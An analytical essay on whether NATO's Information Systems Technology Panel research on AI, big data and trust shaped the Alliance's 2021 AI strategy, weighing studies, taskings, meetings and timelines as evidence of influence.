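# NATO's Information Systems Technology Panel and the Alliance's 2021 AI Strategy

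## The Panel, the strategy and how influence can be shown

The Information Systems Technology (IST) Panel is one of the expert committees through which NATO countries share defence research. Between 2017 and 2021 it ran studies on artificial intelligence (AI), big data and trust in automated systems. In October 2021 the defence ministers of NATO's member countries (the Allies) agreed the Alliance's first AI strategy, which included six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI.

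The Panel's research preceded the 2021 strategy and covered some of the same subjects, but NATO's own account does not directly support the claim that the research shaped the policy. In the public summary of the strategy, NATO mentions neither the Panel nor its parent organisation, and attributes the principles to the Allies' approaches and to international work. Whether the Panel still had an influence depends on how NATO conducts research and makes policy, and on what would count as evidence of a link between the two.

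### How the research works

The Panel belongs to the Science and Technology Organization (STO), NATO's research body. According to NATO's 2023 web page *Science and Technology Organization*, a 2010 summit decision to reform NATO's agencies led to the STO's creation through the merger of an older research organisation with an undersea research centre.

Most of the STO is a network of people employed by other organisations. NATO STO's *STO at a Glance* (2022) counts more than 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts in this network, who are paid by their national employers and work on national defence priorities. An undated brochure, NATO STO's *Science & Technology Organization*, reports that the nations spend an estimated €500 million a year on the shared programme and that NATO's budget provides €6.6 million to support it, which is a ratio of roughly 75 to 1. A Czech notice to would-be participants,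 VTUSP's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), states that the STO is not a grant organisation, that it charges nothing for taking part and that, with rare exceptions, NATO does not cover participants' costs.

Many of the people who write Panel reports work for the same governments that later negotiate NATO policy, which complicates any claim of influence. An idea may appear in both a Panel report and NATO policy because each took it from the same defence ministry, without it passing from one to the other inside NATO.

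The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, the STO's own laboratory, is the exception to the network model. It runs two research ships and is funded entirely by customers who pay for its work. Its biggest customer is Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO strategic command that develops future forces and concepts.

A Science and Technology Board governs the whole organisation. Its national members are typically the officials responsible for their countries' defence research budgets. The NATO Chief Scientist (Bryan Wells, in 2021) chairs the Board and is the senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership, with an office at headquarters in Brussels.

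In 2021, six panels and one modelling group ran the shared research under the Board. NATO STO's *2021 Collaborative Programme of Work* (2021) describes how a study starts. The idea can come from a NATO body, a panel member or a scientist in any participating country. At least four nations must support it. The panel, which usually meets twice a year, must then unanimously approve a written proposal. Finally, the proposal goes to the Board for two weeks under a "silence procedure", meaning it passes unless someone objects.

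Each study or meeting gets an activity code, such as IST-160, in which the letters identify the panel. The code does not show who initiated the work, so a study that headquarters requested looks the same in the catalogue as one that grew out of a scientist's own interest. A request from headquarters would be much better evidence of a link to policy.

The main formats differ a good deal in size and ambition. The counts below come from NATO STO's programme. The usual one-year length of an exploratory team comes from *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), a survey by the Chief Scientist's office of STO research on AI from 2010 to 2021.

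| Format | What it does | IST Panel, 1 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory team | Spends about a year on whether a larger study is worth starting | 11 |
| Research task group | Works on one problem for up to three years and publishes its findings | 24 |
| Research specialists' meeting | Gathers specialists, usually fewer than 100, for two or three days and publishes the proceedings | 3 |
| Specialist team | Gives a quick reaction to a question | 0 |

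The Panel's programme also included a symposium and two workshops. Exploratory teams do not formally count as activities, so the Panel's total was 30, about a tenth of the STO's 298.

Task groups, the most common format, are slow. One that began in 2018 might not publish until 2021 or later, and the pandemic had delayed about a third of the STO's programme by the start of 2021. A group's members could talk to colleagues in their ministries long before their report came out, but such conversations leave little evidence.

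The Panel's mission is to improve the systems that commanders use to communicate, make decisions and handle intelligence, "with a special focus on AI, Interoperability and Cyber Security". Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. The Panel groups its studies into information and knowledge management, system architecture, and communications networks. Granak and colleagues credit the Panel with most of the STO's research on advanced algorithms, the family of methods that includes machine learning.

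But the IST Panel was not the only STO panel working on AI. In early 2021 the human factors panel's programme included a workshop on meaningful human control of AI systems, and the systems analysis panel had a task group on the ethical, legal and moral effects of new technologies. Both topics are close to the six principles. So even if the strategy clearly drew on STO research, that research would not necessarily have come from the IST Panel.

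The structure has changed little since. According to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*, the number of activities has risen to more than 400 a year, and an eighth committee, for early-stage technologies, was due to begin work in 2025. The IST Panel is still working on military AI. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler* lists a new exploratory team for 2025–2026 on frameworks for weighing the risks and opportunities of military AI.

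### Who makes the policy

The STO has only an advisory role. Even the survey by Granak and colleagues, which came from the Chief Scientist's office at headquarters, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or any government.

The International Staff, the roughly 1,000 civilians who work for NATO itself at headquarters, drafts policy. NATO's *International Staff* describes their job as producing policy papers, advising committees, and preparing and following up those committees' decisions. The staff's Emerging Security Challenges Division led policy on AI in 2021. According to Christie (2022), in *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, two of its units dated from 2019: an Innovation Unit, to speed up the adoption of new technology, and a Data Policy Unit, to work out how NATO should treat data as a strategic resource. Christie had first-hand knowledge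 of the Innovation Unit, having been its liaison in 2020 with the staff of a US commission on AI and national security.

The Allies then negotiate. Every member country has a seat at every level of the committee structure in the fields where it takes part, and decisions need consensus "from the top political decision-making body to the most obscure working group", according to NATO's *Committees*. The top body is the North Atlantic Council, whose discussions often start from reports and recommendations by the committees below it, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*. Ministers give the final agreement. *NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter published in December 2021, treats the Alliance as a body that helps its members reach consensus, both on adopting AI and on principles for its responsible use.

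Because the strategy needed consensus, any one of the 30 Allies in 2021 could hold up a sentence it disliked. The safest wording in such a negotiation is wording that governments have already accepted, at home or in another international body. Negotiators are therefore less likely to adopt language from a research finding than a phrase from a national policy, however good the finding is.

Two other NATO bodies are also involved. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCI Agency) builds and runs the Alliance's shared information systems. Its parent organisation, like the STO, answers to the Council, under NATO's *NCI Organisation Charter* (2012). The Innovation Unit designed the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which NATO announced in October 2021. DIANA supports companies whose technologies have both civilian and military uses, and it links national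 test centres.

### The strategy of October 2021

Defence ministers agreed the AI strategy on 21 October 2021. In its announcement, NATO (2021) called AI the most pervasive of seven technologies that the Allies had prioritised, and promised a strategy for each of the others. Ministers approved NATO's first policy on data exploitation at the same time.

NATO has published only a summary of the AI strategy. In it, NATO gives the strategy four aims:

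- to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI in defence
- to speed up the adoption of AI and make Allied systems work better together
- to protect and monitor the Allies' AI technology and their ability to innovate, which includes putting the principles into practice
- to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups.

The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Allies and NATO commit to following them throughout the life of an AI application, from development to use.

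The summary's omission of the STO needs careful interpretation, because the text is short and names very few organisations, with DIANA the main exception. It mentions building on the "existing adoption efforts of several NATO and Allied bodies", which could well include the STO, but that phrase concerns the adoption of AI in general. NATO is more specific about the origin of the principles, pointing to the Allies and to international forums.

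### What would count as influence

The best evidence of the Panel's influence would be a citation of a Panel study in the policy text, or a sentence crediting the STO with an idea. Either would nearly settle the question. The public summary contains neither, and its only footnote explains what "private sector" means. Because the summary cites no research at all, the absence of a Panel study is weak evidence against the Panel's influence and leaves the question open.

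The next strongest evidence is a record of contact, which could be through a tasking (a formal request for work), a briefing, or a person who both worked on the research and helped to draft the policy. NATO STO's highlights for 2021 include a good example of a tasking on another subject. In March of that year, the DPRC, a committee of Allied representatives at headquarters, asked the STO for several pieces of work, including reviews of its research on autonomous and quantum technologies. The equivalent for the six principles would be a request for advice on the responsible use of AI, made before October 2021.

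Briefings are usually harder to use as evidence of influence. The same publication lists the bodies that the Chief Scientist or the Chief Scientist's staff briefed in 2021, including NATO's Military Committee, but without dates and subjects the list shows little more than access. The STO also has an obvious interest in presenting its work as useful, so a statement from the strategy's drafters that they had relied on that work would be stronger evidence than the STO's own claim to have been heard.

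The weakest of the three tests is resemblance: an idea appears first in the research and later in the policy. Here the order of events has to be right. The survey by Granak and colleagues appeared in August 2022, ten months after ministers had agreed the strategy, so it cannot have fed into the text, though the studies it covers may have. The resemblance also has to be specific. At the start of 2021 the Panel had a task group on "Robustness and Accountability in Machine Learning Systems" (IST-169), and both nouns recur in the strategy's principles. Yet engineers, lawyers and governments were all using those words by then. In terms of probability, the weight of a match depends on the ratio

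P(match | the research shaped the text) / P(match | it did not).

For a common word like "accountability", the ratio is close to 1, so the match is almost no evidence of influence. A matching unusual definition, or a distinctive list of measures in the same order, would make the ratio much higher.

Every resemblance should then be checked against other sources that might explain the wording better. The obvious candidates are the principles that some Allies had already adopted, which the summary acknowledges. Christie also writes that NATO's principles build on emerging national commitments. If an earlier national document has the same heading and nearly the same sentence, and its government took part in the negotiations, a looser likeness to a Panel report adds very little evidence of influence on the wording. This would not rule out influence of another kind. Research can help to put a subject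 on the agenda, or persuade officials that a commitment is technically feasible, without contributing to the final text. Showing such effects requires evidence other than the wording of the principles.

The full strategy is not public and may credit sources that the summary leaves out. The drafts and national comments that would show who proposed which phrase are not public either. Granak and colleagues describe three levels of access to STO papers. Some are open to anyone. Most of those on AI are "NATO Unclassified", which despite the name means that readers need a login reserved for Allies, partner nations and NATO staff. A minority are "NATO Restricted" or higher; the STO website lists them, but only people with a need to know can read them. The technology roadmap that defence ministers approved in October 2019, two years before the AI strategy, is also classified.

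Filling these gaps could strengthen or weaken the case for the Panel's influence. A restricted study might contain a close forerunner of one of the principles, but the drafting file might equally show that a national delegation copied in its own ministry's text. Because of the gaps, the tests can establish a link from a public document but cannot rule one out when no such document is found.

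## What the Panel's studies on AI, big data and trust found

The Panel's main work on AI before the strategy dates from spring 2017, when the Science and Technology Board chose "AI and Big Data for Military Decision Making" as a pilot theme. Big data here means data that are too large in volume, too varied or too fast-arriving for conventional systems to handle. The theme gave a common subject to STO research proposals, which are normally made one at a time.

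ACT wanted research on the same subject. In his speech *How will artificial intelligence and disruptive technologies transform military operations and organizations*, Denis Mercier (2018), then ACT's commander, recalled that ACT had told the STO in 2017 what it needed "in terms of big data and artificial intelligence to enhance military decision-making", which is almost the wording of the Board's theme. ACT's request may have prompted the Board's choice, but Mercier gave no month, so the Board may have chosen its theme first.

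ACT's request shows that the researchers had contact with another part of NATO. It is weaker evidence about the six principles, because ACT did not lead NATO's AI policy and had asked for help making better decisions, not for advice on responsible use.

### The Bordeaux meeting of 2018

The first large event on the theme was IST-160, a research specialists' meeting in Bordeaux from 30 May to 1 June 2018. About 300 experts from some 20 NATO countries attended, according to Corrie Poland's article for the US Air Force, *NATO focuses on big data and artificial intelligence*. Attendance was unusually high for a meeting of this type. Mercier credited Bernard Claverie and Hervé Le Guyader, of a French engineering school, with initiating the conference, so demand from ACT was probably not the only reason it was held.

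According to Corrie Poland, the meeting was meant to inform NATO's decisions about buying technology, funding it and using it in operations. Participants also discussed the ethics and law of AI in battle, how to combine automated advice with human judgement, and the danger of "poisoned" data, which an adversary has corrupted to mislead a system.

Individual speakers and authors raised four difficulties with military AI: each system is competent only at a narrow task, its results are hard to verify, good training data are scarce, and rules restrict data sharing between countries. These points were not a joint conclusion of all 300 people.

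The most concrete evidence comes from the NCI Agency, whose staff had been trying out machine learning on NATO's own data. Street, Lenk and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Initial Exploitation of Big Data and AI*, described several trials, including:

- removing duplicate files from the archive of NATO's 13-year ISAF mission in Afghanistan, which ran to several hundred terabytes
- predicting the security classification of documents that had never received one
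- picking out military objects in mission reports, with a model trained on reports that analysts had already processed
- searching a year of system logs for unusual behaviour that might point to an insider threat.

No single tool could do all of this, and the team recommended a small set of inexpensive ones. Expensive specialist software was not always necessary. In the classification trial, a random forest (an open-source method that combines the predictions of many decision trees) performed about as well as a patented algorithm had on the same documents.

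Training data were a problem even with hundreds of terabytes in store. A model that learns from examples needs examples with the right answer attached, and Street and colleagues reported that different analysts sometimes described the same object in different ways. Limited computing power also forced the team to shorten its training sets and try fewer models, with worse results. The cost of comparing records rises quickly, too. To compare every record with every other one takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records, so ten times as many records means roughly a hundred times as much work. (The paper calls this growth exponential, but it is quadratic.)

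Usable data was also scarce outside NATO's own systems. Roberto Guerrero, the US Air Force official responsible for operational energy, told the meeting that his office had trouble obtaining enough accurate data on the service's fuel use.

Some of the agency's tasks were easy to verify and others were very hard. To find duplicates quickly, software can reduce each record to a short code called a hash and look for matching codes. Two different records in a huge archive will occasionally share a code, so the team's rule was to confirm each match by comparing the full contents, which is conclusive. No equivalent check exists for the predicted classification of a document that nobody has classified, because the only standard is another person's opinion.

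According to Street and colleagues, a correlation of more than 70% between a model's output and human assessments counts as very good in many use cases. They concluded from this that machine learning was unlikely to replace people fully in decision making, and that it should direct their attention to what matters. The figure reflects 2018 methods and is a poor guide to what current models can do. It was also hard to interpret at the time because, as Street and colleagues acknowledge, few people had measured how well human assessors agree with one another. If two analysts agree only three quarters of the time, a model that matches either of them 70% of the time agrees with them nearly as often as they agree with each other.

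Mercier was more open to automation. He described a soldier under fire who calls for support. In 2018 the request went to an operations centre, which ordered artillery fire or an air strike, and a controller or drone then guided the aircraft to the target. In the digital version he proposed, a system would locate the soldier, find every suitable vehicle, aircraft and sensor nearby, and offer several responses with different levels of risk. A person would still decide "if this is our choice", and the rules of engagement would determine which steps were automatic. Street and colleagues kept a human involved because the models were not accurate enough, whereas Mercier treated human control as a policy choice that better accuracy alone would not decide.

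His example of data sharing came from civil aviation, where an aircraft manufacturer could not explain a recurring engine fault. The companies flying the aircraft gave a contractor data on the whole plane, and the contractor traced the fault to a sensor in the tail whose readings had stayed within the accepted margin of error. This would be harder for NATO because the member countries own most of the data and would first have to agree on who may see what. Security rules are another obstacle. Street and colleagues noted that large data sets can move between NATO's security domains only upwards, to a more highly classified one.

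Even inside the STO, expectations for the near term were modest. In a Defence IQ interview, *Transforming ISR capabilities through AI, Machine Learning and Big Data*, the then Chief Scientist mentioned what was apparently the Bordeaux meeting and said that in many cases the real effect on military decisions was still to come.

### IST-173 and the living roadmap

IST-173 was the Panel's attempt to organise all this research. It ran from 2018 to 2020 and published its report in January 2021, nine months before ministers agreed the strategy. It was a specialist team, as the group stated in its own report, although NATO's 2022 review of AI research labels it a specialists' meeting. Specialist teams are meant to respond quickly, so two years was a long time for one.

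ACT, the NCI Agency and CMRE, the STO's laboratory, all had members on the team. ACT had asked for the research, and the NCI Agency knew from its own trials what NATO's data were like. Membership is better evidence of contact than a briefing, because members help to shape a team's conclusions and can report them to their own organisations before publication. But none of the three was responsible for drafting the AI strategy at headquarters. For the team's ideas to reach the drafters this way, someone at ACT or the agency would have had to pass them on. Mercier had such a role in mind for ACT in 2018, when he thought its partnership with the STO, signed that March, was especially important for presenting conclusions and recommendations to political leaders.

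The team's method was mission-oriented research, which starts from a desired result and works back to the studies needed to achieve it. Planners begin with a grand challenge, a problem too broad for any one project, such as making better military decisions with AI and big data, and turn it into one or more missions. Each mission has a definite target, and usually a deadline, so that people can tell afterwards whether it succeeded. Projects supply the parts of each mission and may test rival solutions to the same problem. In the usual example, the Apollo programme, the challenge was competition in space, the mission was to land people on the Moon before 1970, and the projects included a rocket and a guidance computer.

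A hypothetical military mission could be based on Mercier's soldier. By a given year, a call for support should reach every suitable Allied unit nearby within a few seconds. One project would develop a common format for data on the position of forces. Another would find a safe way to move those data between countries' networks, and a third would design a screen that shows commanders how reliable each suggested response is. If nobody was working on one of these projects, the plan would have a visible gap.

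An approach like this is harder to apply in the STO, which gives no grants, than in an organisation with its own research budget. The Board could use a roadmap to show nations what was missing and invite them to fill the gap, but it could not hire a team to do so.

To find the gaps, IST-173 first had to establish what the STO was already doing. Its map of relevant activities grew from about 70 to about 100 in a year. Some of that growth may reflect a better search, or scientists adding "AI" to the description of existing work, so AI research itself may have grown more slowly. The change still shows how quickly such a map went out of date, and why the team wanted a roadmap that somebody would keep updating instead of a single report.

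The team listed gaps in six areas. Most of them match contributions to the Bordeaux meeting, as the table shows. The table uses the ordinary definitions.

| Gap | What it means | Related point at Bordeaux |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Systematic error, often learned from unrepresentative data | Analysts describe the same object differently (Street and colleagues), which is a neighbouring problem |
| Explainability | People can understand why a system gave a result | Forces need people who can explain what algorithms recommend (Mercier) |
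| Trust | Users rely on a system as much as its performance deserves | Decision makers must know the limits of the tools (Street and colleagues) |
| Human control | People can direct a system and stop it | NATO must decide how much autonomy is necessary and acceptable in its future surveillance systems (Mercier) |
| Labelled data | Examples with the right answer attached | Training requires reports that analysts have already processed (Street and colleagues) |
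| Shared data infrastructure | Common means of storing and exchanging data | Making NATO's data available at scale beyond the system that produced them was a new idea (Street and colleagues) |

This is a list of subjects on which the team thought the Allies needed more research. By calling bias a gap, the team recommended that scientists study it, but did not propose that governments commit to reducing it. A policy drafter could still have used the list as a guide to where military AI was likely to cause trouble. Half of the list, though, treats data and trust more as ways to make AI work than as reasons to restrain its use. An explanation can help an engineer find a fault or an investigator decide who was responsible, and the list alone does not show which purpose the team had in mind.

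The report offered three options for maintaining the roadmap. It is unclear which, if any, the STO chose. The Chief Scientist's 2022 review surveyed AI research across the STO, but a retrospective review does not replace a regularly revised plan. If the roadmap lapsed, its direct influence would have depended mostly on who read the report in the nine months before the strategy.

### Trust and human control

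Trust in AI was also the subject of longer technical studies. The Panel's task group on robustness and accountability in machine learning, IST-169, was the successor to an earlier activity, IST-144. Robustness has a standard mathematical definition. A classifier f is robust around an input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε,

where ε is a limit that the tester sets. If a system recognises a photograph of a tank, for example, altering a few pixels should not turn the tank into a bus. Engineers can test this property, and for some models they can prove it. It is nevertheless a narrow guarantee. It covers only changes smaller than ε, and it gives no assurance that the original answer was correct. A model trained on poisoned data can be wrong about x and just as wrong about everything near it.

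Accountability depends more on the organisation around a model than on the model itself. Records of the training data, the software version and each decision can help an investigator reconstruct what happened, and a technical study can show which records are feasible to keep. Governments still have to decide which person or office must answer for what happened.

IST-178 looked at users' trust, particularly in displayed information. A commander may see only a map or a chart, with no sign of the processing behind it. In the NCI Agency's work, Street and colleagues had already warned that the agency's dashboards could show inaccurate results if a system's managers changed its data format without telling the analysts. A user would have no obvious reason to doubt the display, and making the learning algorithm more robust would not help, because the fault lies in the data supplied to the display.

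The Panel's work on human factors in command had the code IST-157. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), a multinational project under that code from NATO's command and control centre of excellence (C2COE), dealt with keeping people involved when AI supports command and control. A human "in the loop" has to approve an action before the system takes it, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. The project material quotes an earlier multinational campaign's conclusion that designers and operators of autonomous systems have to consider the level of human control. The concern was therefore not new in 2020, and a NATO drafter could have met it outside the Panel's work.

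Human approval can also be a weak safeguard, because an operator who has two seconds to respond, or who sees only the machine's recommendation, may approve nearly everything. Meaningful human control, an idea intended to address this problem, depends on whether the person has enough time, knowledge and authority to make a real choice.

The STO's most direct treatment of that idea came from another panel, which covers human factors. Its HFM-322 activity examined the key characteristics of meaningful human control of AI-based systems, what influences it and how to design for it. NATO STO included HFM-322 among the highlights of 2021, but this does not establish whether its results were available before the ministers met in October.

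Later work from the human factors panel suggests that the concept was still unsettled. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which draws on the work of task group HFM-330, gives several reasons for human involvement, including performance, safety, legality and ethical commitments, and reports that its form varies with the system and its use. In January 2026 the STO released another report on the subject by a task group of the same panel, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector, describing what appears to be the same report, wrote that there was broad agreement on the need for meaningful human control but not on what it entails in practice. The task group treated such control as part of a larger system of people and technology, rather than a feature that engineers can add to a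 machine.

The drafters of the 2021 strategy probably had no settled STO definition to borrow if the STO's own specialists were still working one out in 2026. They could still have taken from the research the general point that human control needs attention during design as well as during use.

### The meeting of October 2021

The Panel's next meeting on AI, IST-190, took place on 5 and 6 October 2021. Ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October, and the meeting's papers came out in December, too late to shape it. The strategy needed the consent of 30 governments, so its text was probably close to final by the time the Panel met, though a participant could in principle still have passed an idea from the meeting to NATO headquarters.

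## How research advice reached NATO's technology agenda

The STO's most direct route to policy was through the Chief Scientist's office at headquarters. From 2019, much of that office's advice concerned emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), such as AI, which NATO has identified as likely to change defence. The AI strategy was one product of this wider agenda. If the IST Panel influenced NATO without affecting the wording of the six principles, it probably did so by contributing to this agenda.

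The order of events limits which advice could have affected which decision.

| Date | Research and advice | NATO policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | First STO trends report; two workshops on EDTs | – |
| October–December 2019 | – | Ministers approve a roadmap for seven technologies; leaders endorse them in London |
| March 2020 | *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* | – |
| January 2021 | IST-173 report | – |
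| February 2021 | STO table-top exercise; first report of an outside Advisory Group | Ministers endorse the EDT strategy |
| March 2021 | – | A headquarters committee gives the STO four tasks |
| October 2021 | – | Ministers agree the AI strategy and the data policy |
| May–August 2022 | Horizon scan and research review on AI | – |

### How AI joined the list

The STO's panels write Technology Watch Cards, short assessments of how mature a technology is and what it might do for NATO's forces or an adversary's. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) relied heavily on almost 100 of these cards. In 2017, an STO report based on earlier cards had already listed AI, social media and drones among twelve technology areas. The cards gave the IST Panel a regular way to reach headquarters, but Reding and Eaton credit them to the panels collectively, so the Panel's share is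 unclear.

In 2018 the STO held two workshops with strong support from ACT and the NCI Agency. Scientists and military staff chose ten disruptive technologies, including applications of AI, and three disruptive themes: ethics, culture and the environment. The STO's network had therefore raised ethics before ministers approved their roadmap, though many other people were also raising it by then.

After a meeting of defence ministers in July 2019, NATO's Science and Technology Organization, Allied Command Transformation and the International Staff's Emerging Security Challenges Division had what Reding and Eaton call a "vigorous debate" about emerging and disruptive technologies. In October the ministers approved a roadmap for seven of them: data, AI, autonomy, space, hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound), quantum technologies and biotechnology. Secretary General Jens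 Stoltenberg said the roadmap would also help Allies consider "legal and ethical norms".

The debate is good evidence of contact, because the same division later led the work on AI policy. It shows that the STO had a say in NATO's choice of technologies two years before the AI strategy, but not that the STO advised on what responsible use should mean.

The STO was part of the discussion but could not dictate the result. Reding and Eaton write only that the work behind their report "informed, and was in turn informed by" these developments. The presence of AI on both the STO's lists and the ministers' list is weak evidence of the STO's influence, since almost any list of important military technologies in 2019 would have included it. Novel materials and manufacturing are a better test. The STO added them to its report as an eighth area based on its own foresight work, but they were not on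 the ministers' list, and NATO's priorities in 2021 were still the original seven.

### From the Trends report to the 2021 technology strategy

The Trends report is dated March 2020, and NATO's Deputy Secretary General launched it on 4 May. It came too late to help put AI on the leaders' list in London, but the cards and workshops it drew on were early enough to have contributed. Reding and Eaton expected data, AI and autonomy, particularly in combination, to have a significant military effect within five to ten years.

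The report was also poorly suited to conveying the IST Panel's specific findings. Besides the cards and workshops, it drew on published forecasts, Google search data and the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a chart of expectations about new technologies. An idea about AI that an official took from the report may therefore have originated outside NATO. The table that matches EDTs to STO research priorities lists legal and ethical implications under autonomy but has no equivalent entry under AI.

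In March 2020, nineteen months before ministers agreed NATO's AI strategy, the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) wrote in its *2019 Highlights* that its research themes "can readily inform the development of an artificial intelligence (AI) strategy". This shows that the STO saw an opportunity to help, but not that anyone accepted its offer.

More advice followed in 2020. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's (STO) *2020 Highlights* mention seminars, a series of "food for thought" papers by the Chief Scientist, and the STO's participation in the Innovation Board and the Data Exploitation Working Group. Serving on these bodies gave the STO repeated contact with policy staff. The Chief Scientist's papers, however, dealt with broad subjects such as technological uncertainty and how emerging and disruptive technologies might combine.

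ACT had its own channel to headquarters. According to a report on a 2020 conference (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023), Rear Admiral Tammen described ACT's major effort that year as advising the Military Committee on the seven technologies, in support of a strategy for implementing the EDT agenda. ACT had also helped with the STO's workshops, so the same idea could have reached headquarters through either organisation.

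Defence ministers endorsed the resulting strategy, "Foster and Protect: NATO's Coherent Implementation Strategy on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies", in February 2021. NATO calls it its overarching strategy on these technologies. According to C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO’s new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech*, NATO planned to foster the technologies through specific funding and closer links with innovation hubs, and to release strategies on AI and data by the summer. The AI strategy came out in October, later than planned.

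NATO has also described the February strategy as "underpinned by robust principles of responsible use". If that accurately describes the text ministers saw, responsible use was part of NATO policy eight months before the six principles. IST-173 had published its report only a month before the February strategy, so the published version had very little time to affect the text.

The STO's table-top exercise also took place in February 2021. Over two afternoons, more than 180 participants from the STO, the wider NATO organisation and the EU Military Staff explored how EDTs might affect operations. They worked in sixteen groups, each going through the phases of a military campaign. The Chief Scientist's office later briefed several headquarters bodies on the results.

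According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's (STO) *2021 Highlights*, the exercise "significantly supported further analysis activities such as the EDT Implementation Strategy". Ministers endorsed the strategy in the same month, so the exercise probably contributed more to the follow-up than to the strategy's text. The STO made the most immediate use of the results, spending two more days comparing them with its own research programme to find gaps.

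In March 2021, the Deputy Permanent Representatives Committee (DPRC) at NATO headquarters, made up of the deputies to the Allies' ambassadors, asked the STO to review research on autonomous and quantum technologies. It also asked the STO to look for "weak signals", early signs of technologies that may become important, and to contribute to a picture of scientific developments in adversary and competitor states. The committee did not name AI in any of these tasks.

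The review of autonomy probably covered some AI, because the STO classifies many of its projects as both. But the committee had asked what research existed, not how forces should use AI responsibly. The STO was due to deliver its combined report in early 2022, after the AI strategy. NATO already expected to finish that strategy in the summer of 2021, which may be why the committee asked about other technologies.

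### The claim about data policy

The NATO Science and Technology Organization makes its clearest claim to have influenced policy in this period in its highlights for 2020. It says there that NATO was using advice from a group called SAS-111 to develop its data exploitation policy, and it calls the group's guide "a major reference" for the new policy. Ministers approved that policy on the same day as the AI strategy.

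SAS-111 studied how military headquarters collect and manage data during operations. It found that headquarters struggled mainly with the variety of their data sets, which were incomplete and hard to access, and less with the volume of data or the speed at which it arrived. The group recommended better planning, training and tools, and data specialists on the staff.

This case is much stronger than any for the AI principles, because the STO names both the study and the policy, and the dates fit. Confirmation from the people who drafted the policy would make it stronger still. Jackie Eaton, one of the group's two leaders, may also be the J. Eaton who co-wrote the Trends report in the Chief Scientist's office. If so, someone who helped write the study was at headquarters and could explain it.

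But SAS-111, the study that the STO said had affected policy, belonged to the systems analysis panel. The IST-173 team had also called for a policy on sharing and storing data. In its summary of IST-173, on the page before, the STO reports only that the gaps the team found were leading to more STO research.

### Who pays, who asks and who uses the results

ACT's relationship with the STO is closest at CMRE, where ACT, as the main customer, can specify what it needs. The programmes it pays for cover submarine hunting, mine clearance, unmanned vessels and marine environmental data. The European Commission and individual nations pay for additional projects. CMRE uses AI, for example to track shipping with satellite data, but these programmes address military capabilities and have little to do with rules for responsible use.

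The nations pay for the IST Panel's work, and ACT mainly contributes people and a use for the results. Candace Eshelman-Haynes of ACT and Hervé Le Guyader, one of the initiators of the Bordeaux meeting, signed the summary of IST-157 in the STO's 2021 highlights. The IST-157 group built ANTICIPE, a prototype for processing and evaluating critical information in near real time, and planned to try it in a major NATO exercise in 2020. The exercise was cancelled because of the pandemic, so the group set up a successor, IST-192, to run the trial in 2022.

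According to a summary from the NATO Science and Technology Organization, IST-157 directly benefited three of ACT's concepts for command and control. The summary also argues that military AI must remain under appropriate human control, and proposes a common standard for describing what the operator and the machine each do, which would help commanders plan with systems from several countries. This Panel study had an identifiable user inside NATO, ACT, but ACT did not lead the work on AI policy.

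The NCI Agency contributes to the Panel's work more than it receives advice from it. The agency supported the 2018 workshops and helped with the DPRC's tasks, and its experts worked on Panel studies such as IST-147, which covered military uses of internet-connected devices. Because the agency builds NATO's information systems, it can also apply a technical finding without waiting for a new policy.

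The STO and the agency produced a horizon scan on AI, a quick review of one scientific subject, in May 2022. According to Reding and Eaton, the STO's scans typically take two to six months, and by 2020 they had covered laser weapons, quantum technologies and 3D imaging. The STO therefore had a format fast enough to advise on AI before NATO adopted the strategy in October 2021, but the AI scan came seven months later. Both the scan and the Chief Scientist's review of AI research, which followed in August 2022, were available before NATO revised the strategy in 2024.

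Allied leaders agreed to launch DIANA at their Brussels summit in June 2021, four months before ministers agreed the AI strategy. During 2021 the STO was still working out how it could support DIANA and benefit from it, so research advice is unlikely to have reached the strategy through DIANA.

The STO's formal mandate is now broader. Defence ministers endorsed a new science and technology strategy on 5 June 2025, in which NATO (2025) calls the field a crucial contributor to the Alliance's success. The strategy's three goals include better foresight and more investment in AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology, according to a summary by NATO (2025). This mandate may make officials more willing to ask for scientific advice, but it is weak evidence of how often they follow it.

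NATO also wants quicker practical results. NATO's *Emerging and disruptive technologies* presents new technology partly as a way to fill immediate gaps in military capability, which could favour short projects over three-year studies. NATO is still releasing new technology strategies, including its first on next-generation communication networks, such as 5G, 6G and satellite links, in November 2026 (NATO, 2026). The STO had examined "5G and beyond" in 2020, but the subject is too widely studied for the overlap to show that the STO's work influenced the strategy.

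### Evidence that the advice was used

Some STO research can be traced to its users. Researchers in a task group called SCI-260 drafted a NATO standard for the systems that protect aircraft from attack. They delivered the draft in December 2018, and the Allies began ratifying the standard in November 2020.

The STO's work on COVID-19 was closer to policy advice. Foreign ministers asked NATO's scientists for help in April 2020. SAS-169, a team from the systems analysis panel, studied how the pandemic might affect the military and had preliminary results by December. In 2021 the Chief Scientist's office arranged a workshop between the team and the Secretary General's Policy Planning Unit. The request, the study and the recipient are all on record, and the process was much faster than that of a typical task group.

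No similar record links the Panel's AI studies to the strategy, although the STO had invited its researchers to provide one. In the 2021 highlights, the editors accidentally left their instructions to contributors in the summary of a wargaming study. They asked contributors to explain how their results had been used, adding that "significant policy decisions informed by S&T results are especially relevant". The summary of IST-157 mentions better command systems and growing demand for demonstrations of ANTICIPE, but no policy decision.

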